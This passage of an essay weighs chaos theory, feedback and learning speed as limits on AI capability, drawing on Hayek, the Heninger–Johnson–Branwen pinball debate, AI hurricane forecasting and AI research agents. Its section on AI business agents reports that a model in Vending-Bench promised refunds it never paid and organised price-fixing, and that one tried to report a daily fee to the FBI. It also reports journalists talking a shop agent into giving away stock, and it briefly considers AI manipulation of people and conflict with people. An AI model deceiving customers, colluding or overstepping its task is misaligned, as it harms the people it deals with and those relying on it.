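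Helped by events, central banks brought inflation back towards its target after forecasts had been badly wrong. This is much more limited than steering an economy. Central banks can use interest rates to slow spending across a whole country, but not to set the level of productivity or choose which industries grow.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how an economy can coordinate millions of activities without a controller who understands them all. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, although most don't know why. A planner would have to collect what each manufacturer knows about their own machines, customers and substitutes. Much of that knowledge quickly goes out of date, and some of it is hard to put into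 words.

In the simplest textbook account, this process is a form of integral action. The price rises at a rate proportional to the shortage and stops changing only when supply equals demand. As with the heater, this doesn't guarantee stability. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods in which this kind of adjustment makes prices cycle forever.

Laboratory markets support part of Hayek's argument. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer traders make random bids and offers, with the single restriction that they could not trade at a loss. The traders had no memory and no model of the market, yet they obtained nearly all the possible gains from trade. Most of this efficiency came from the trading rules. But these traders exchanged only one good, whereas a real manufacturer has to decide whether to build a factory that will take five years to pay for itself.

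A market therefore needs no central model, although firms still forecast their own costs and sales. It also doesn't aim at a state that anybody has chosen. When cod become scarce, their price rises, which makes it more profitable to chase those that remain. A boat's owner loses little by taking a fish that would have bred, because other boats might have caught it anyway. The price doesn't reflect the damage to next year's stock, so governments set quotas. The failures of Soviet planning, often cited against planners, don't test Hayek's claim about knowledge in isolation, because Soviet managers also had poor incentives and good reasons to falsify their reports.

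### AI agents in business

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can run a small business in such a market. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human player, but in its worst run it ended with less than $500. Models sometimes misjudged when a delivery would arrive and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

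Anthropic then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave employees a discount although nearly all its customers were employees. It had enough information to avoid these losses but didn't use it consistently, which was a bigger problem than predicting demand.

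A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and went much better, with few loss-making weeks. The agent also had better records of its costs and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped little because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the shop and talked the agent into giving away its stock, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A simulator with well-behaved customers would not have revealed this weakness.

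Scores in simulation continued to rise. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model made some of its profit by promising customers refunds and not paying them, and in a version with competing machines it organised a price-fixing agreement. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and the simulation had no court or regulator to penalise either practice.

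## What follows for forecasts of AI capability

Andon Labs could estimate how much a good strategy would earn in its vending simulation because its staff wrote it. Nobody can do the same for a real economy, a fishery or a war. People who forecast AI capabilities therefore disagree about how far the best possible performance exceeds human performance. Some argue that chaos keeps this gap small in many domains.

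### The argument for low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. They describe two kinds of task at which it could barely outperform people. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others have a "low ceiling", because they are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly.

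Heninger and Johnson argue for low ceilings on AI capability because even a superintelligence can't forecast a chaotic system past its prediction horizon. Planning requires a forecast of what each plan would lead to, so intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic domains. They don't claim that it becomes useless there, and they accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed.

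*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example in which three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a level, frictionless table, with gaps of length L between them. The player launches a ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so they hit it at slightly different angles, and their paths then diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

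d′ = (2L/R)·d.

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the distance between two balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres), they are about 0.04 millimetres apart after eight bounces and 2.4 centimetres apart after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it.

As with the doubling rule, better equipment hardly helps. Making a launcher a million times more precise, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the forecast by only eight or nine bounces. Quantum mechanics then prevents further progress, because setting the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

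### What expert players do

The calculation is sound, but it concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch. Pinball players have flippers, and Heninger acknowledges that professionals do far better than chance. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. Heninger thinks this is consistent with the argument because these players succeed by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table.

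The writer Gwern Branwen replied that it refutes the argument. Heninger set out to show a limit on how well any intelligence could play, but the calculation doesn't involve scores. We would learn just as little from it about the best possible score if the horizon were 120 bounces instead of 12. According to Branwen, experts can keep playing for days and stop mainly because of fatigue.

Branwen and Heninger describe expert play in the same way, so their dispute is largely about which task has a ceiling. Branwen is right that Heninger hasn't found a ceiling on scoring points. But there is a ceiling on how long a player can keep the ball among the three disks just by choosing how to launch it, and intelligence can't raise it.

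A forecast of AI performance therefore has to consider whether the task lets the agent avoid the unpredictable part. Branwen describes an agent with two actions, one that starts an unpredictable process and one that always gives the maximum reward. The agent should always choose the second and never needs to learn anything about the first. Real tasks don't always offer such a choice. An insurance company can refuse to cover houses on a flood plain, but the local emergency service still has to deal with the floods.

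Branwen also points out that an agent seeking a high score could open the machine and change its settings, or steer the ball with a magnet. Similarly, a government that can't steer hurricanes can reduce the damage they cause by discouraging people from building on the coast. This doesn't require forecasting any particular storm's path, but it takes decades and depends on how people respond to the policy.

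### Trading speed for prediction or strength

Branwen's more general claim is that fast reactions, good predictions and strong actuators can replace one another. The formula for the growth of errors shows how far this is true. If the next correction takes effect after a time h, a measurement error of ε has by then grown to about

ε·e^(λh).

The actuator has to be able to cancel a deviation of this size.

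Suppose deviations grow tenfold every second, the sensor is accurate to one millimetre, and the actuator can correct deviations of up to ten millimetres. The controller then has one second to act. A sensor ten times as accurate or an actuator ten times as strong would give it two seconds. But if the controller could act only once every ten seconds, it would need a sensor or an actuator a billion times better. So Branwen is right that precision, strength and speed can replace one another, but precision and strength are very poor substitutes for speed when the delay is long.

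This helps explain why fast controllers can do well without predicting much. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A high-speed camera detects the shape the person's hand is forming, and the robot forms the winning shape milliseconds later, so it doesn't have to predict the person's choice. Kapitza's pendulum doesn't use a sensor. A motor keeps the pendulum upright by shaking its pivot up and down quickly. If the pendulum is 20 centimetres long with its weight at the end, and the pivot moves one centimetre either way, about 32 shakes a second are enough.

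Branwen also argues that instability makes small actions powerful, and the experiments on chaotic systems confirm this. But the doubling rule is a counterexample to Branwen's further claim that a system that is very sensitive at some points must be insensitive elsewhere: errors double at every step, whatever the current number is. Small actions are also useful only to an agent that can work out which ones to take, as the failure of Miyoshi and Sun's random nudges showed.

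### Where feedback cannot help

Heninger's argument still applies when the agent can't make corrections. The player can't touch the ball while it is among the disks, and no existing device can reliably push a real storm. Long delays have a similar effect, because the deviation grows exponentially while the controller waits. An agent that can act only once is in the same position as the player at the launch.

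Opponents can also remove the advantage of speed. If both players of rock-paper-scissors write down their choices in advance, the fast robot hand no longer helps. A person who chooses by rolling a die will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, however intelligent the opponent is. This puts a low ceiling on the opponent's performance, although people who choose without a die tend to fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. Opponents with fast feedback can also cancel a small push before it grows. If an agent tries to tip a market with a few well-timed trades, other traders may reverse the price change within seconds.

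A limit on forecasting matters less in a contest if both sides face it. If nobody can forecast a market more than a week ahead, a trader who can forecast it four days ahead still has an advantage over one who can manage only three. Even a modest improvement on human forecasting could therefore be decisive in finance or war.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Another reply is that the argument would also rule out human success. People can't forecast chaotic systems either, and they need forecasts to plan, yet they have travelled to the moon and survived winters in Antarctica. These successes show that chaos doesn't make planning hopeless, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim that it does. They argue that AI may have little room to outperform people in some domains.

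Human success doesn't show how much better AI could do, because people may have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, or only a small part of it. To argue for a low ceiling on AI capability in a particular domain, one would have to show both that little structure remains to be found and that no one can work around the unpredictable part, and chaos theory alone shows neither.

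Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over somebody. But manipulation rarely depends on long forecasts. A con artist talks to a victim every day and adjusts, without needing to predict what the victim will say next month. Chaos may mean that a manipulator has to stay in touch, in which case cutting off contact would give the victim some protection. An AI system that somebody talks to every day would already have that contact.

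A further argument concerns how hard it is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One possible route is to simulate a whole brain, so building AGI would be at most as hard as that. If neurons amplify tiny differences, the simulation might have to include individual proteins or even atoms, which would raise this upper limit. This has little bearing on current AI systems, because nobody built them by copying a brain. Even a simulated brain might not need to reproduce one person's exact thoughts, just as a useful climate simulation doesn't need to produce rain on the same days as the real climate.

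### How far ahead it pays to see

Branwen cites an economic model to support the view that agents with more control over outcomes need less long-range forecasting. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, ask which forecasts are most valuable to somebody who can keep adjusting a decision. One example is a firm whose best level of production changes from period to period. In each period, the firm's loss is

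½·(X − θ)² + ½·α·(X − X₀)²,

where X is its new level of production, X₀ is the previous level, θ is the best level for that period, and α sets the cost of adjusting. Squaring the change makes sudden moves expensive. Changing production by ten units at once costs ten times as much as changing it by one unit in each of ten periods, so early warnings save money.

The firm receives new forecasts for all future periods in every period. Millner and Heyen suppose that it has a fixed total amount of forecasting precision to divide among forecasts for near and distant periods. They find that it should put most of the total into forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjusting is very expensive. This is because the firm receives better forecasts for a distant period as that period comes closer, and can still adjust then.

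In their formula for the best decision, the distant future counts for little. With α = 3, adjusting is so expensive that the firm follows less than a tenth of the variation in the best level of production. If it also values each period 5% less than the one before, its new level is a weighted average, with 58% of the weight on its previous level, 19% on the best level expected for the current period, 11% on the next period's, and so on. All periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1%.

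This is good evidence that being able to make frequent adjustments reduces the need for long forecasts, but it doesn't quite support Branwen's point, because the firm can adapt to conditions but can't influence them. Millner and Heyen consider the model a fair picture of a town adapting to climate change, but not of the world trying to limit it. Influence can reduce the need for long forecasts, as it does for a heating controller that can keep a room at 20 degrees in any weather. It can also increase that need, as it does with emissions, which affect temperatures for decades and are hard to reverse.

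The model also assumes that an error of a given size always does the same harm, so it doesn't cover cases such as bankruptcy or the extinction of a fish stock. One-off decisions are another exception. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops if the weather turns bad a couple of months after planting.

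### Were hurricane forecasters near their ceiling?

Hurricane forecasting is an unusual test of the argument because, shortly before AI models arrived, experts asked whether they were near a limit. By 2021, according to the AEA, predictions of a hurricane's path three days ahead were more accurate than one-day predictions had been 40 years earlier. But Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), who both worked at the US National Hurricane Center, noted in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* that improvements seemed to have slowed or even stopped. They suggested that the limit might be near or already reached.

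Zhou and Toth proposed a different interpretation of the same data in *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Forecasts* (2020). Forecasters measure their errors against a storm's observed position, which isn't exactly its true position. If observations are typically off by 10 miles and the true forecast error falls from 20 miles to 10, the measured error falls only from about 22 to 14. They concluded in *TC track prediction revisited* (2022) that the prospects for better forecasts remained good.

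The AI cyclone forecasts of 2026 support their view. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the company's model could give an extra day of warning. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September the model had predicted storms' paths that season more accurately than the National Hurricane Center in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

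Hurricane Isaias struck the western Florida Panhandle in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall there from the start, while conventional models first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but this forecast is consistent with the results for the season.

So the earlier methods had not reached the limit of prediction in 2018, although well-placed experts thought they might have. A slowdown in progress can mean only that one method is running out of improvements. The AI model's success is consistent with chaos theory, because the model moved forecasts closer to the prediction horizon without removing it. Nobody knows how many more days of useful warning are possible.

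The new model also builds on earlier human work. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models had created the baseline on which the AI models trained. He said that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next, so specialists still decide how to combine them, as eNCA reports. AI models also differ from one another, and Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, cautions against treating them as a group.

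The extra day of warning is valuable, even though it gives no one control over the storm, because an evacuation takes time and is hard to reverse. In that respect, evacuating is more like planting a crop than adjusting a factory's output.

### Learning at the speed of the world

Richens and colleagues infer a limit on AI capability that doesn't depend on chaos. If a general agent's choices always reveal an accurate model of its environment, training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning the model, and they think it may be much harder. Where learning the model in advance isn't feasible, nothing guarantees that the agent will succeed at long tasks. It will have to learn partly during the task, no faster than it can interact with the world.

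The limit described by Richens and colleagues concerns a different kind of ignorance from the one in Heninger and Johnson's argument. It applies to an agent that hasn't learned how the system responds, even if the agent can measure everything. Heninger and Johnson's prediction horizon applies even to an agent that knows every law of nature, as long as it can't measure the present exactly. Richens and colleagues judge an agent against the best possible policy, so an agent can meet their standard and still usually fail if that policy usually fails. Chaos can make the best possible policy less successful, while the difficulty of learning a model determines how close an agent can get to that policy's performance.

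How fast an agent can learn from trials depends on how fast the world returns results. By a rough calculation, estimating a probability near 50% to within about five percentage points takes around 100 independent trials. A wind-tunnel agent that tries something every six milliseconds could collect them in under a second. A central bank that learned from one result each quarter would need 25 years. A fishery manager with one survey a year would need a century, and the fishery would have changed long before then.

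AI systems could reduce these times. Many copies of an agent could run trials side by side and share what they learn, much as a clinical trial treats hundreds of patients at once. But if a treatment takes five years to show its effect, a trial with a thousand patients will still take five years. An agent may also need fewer trials if it already knows a lot about similar systems. It can also practise in a simulator, as the controllers of plasma shape did, if the system's equations are known well enough to build one.

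A forecast based on the theorem is less certain than the theorem. An agent without a guarantee that covers every goal may still achieve the goals people care about. People, too, can learn from experience only as fast as events happen, and nobody has shown that they are close to the best possible learners. So the limit is better evidence about how quickly an AI system could master an unfamiliar domain than about how far it could eventually surpass people there.

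### Tasks that are hard to check

Slow or unreliable feedback also affects work that doesn't involve controlling a physical system. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. A programmer can run tests and learn within seconds whether the code works, but a scientist may not learn for months whether a research question was a good choice.

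In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on two unpublished research papers. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

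The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Better training might correct that without faster feedback. The experiment is also very small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

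Even if agents overcome these weaknesses, the parts of the work they can't accelerate will limit the overall speedup, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of a project a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only about nine times faster. If it accelerates half the work by the same factor, the project goes about twice as fast.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to society. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will matter more. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this bottleneck as a problem to work on and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Such simulations would need a model of the body that accurately predicts the effects of new drugs, so the difficulty of learning that model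 could still limit how fast drugs are developed.

### Which forecasts the evidence bears on

The evidence most clearly supports forecasts that AI will control more fast physical processes that nobody can predict far ahead. Chaos is a poor reason to expect failure where sensors and actuators are fast and only a few kinds of deviation grow. Learned controllers have already held real plasmas in shape. More likely obstacles are weak actuators, simulators that are wrong about something important, and machines too expensive to practise on. The sampling limit is a reason to expect success mainly on systems whose structure engineers partly understand.

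The evidence suggests that progress towards broad autonomy will be uneven. AI should advance fastest where it can check results quickly, practise safely or learn from large records, and more slowly where each result takes months or years. This is evidence against forecasts in which a system becomes competent at everything through thought alone, but not against general agents as such. Networks can learn models that nobody programmed into them, and the hurricane forecasts show that a learned model can surpass those that experts spent decades improving. The evidence doesn't show when either outcome would happen.

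The evidence is most discouraging for long-range steering of a society. The effects of a policy take years to appear, people respond to the policy, and opponents try to undo it. AI is more likely to help keep a few variables within bounds, as interest-rate rules try to do with inflation, than to bring a country to a chosen state decades ahead. How much more it could do depends on whether the main difficulty is poor measurement or people's reactions. An AI system that followed millions of transactions a day would get much faster feedback than any government has had, but people could still change their behaviour in response.

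These limits are much less reassuring about harm. Steering a society to a particular state requires continual corrections, but someone who only wants to disrupt it can accept many different outcomes. An AI system in conflict with people would also only need to predict and react better than its opponents, not forecast the world decades ahead.
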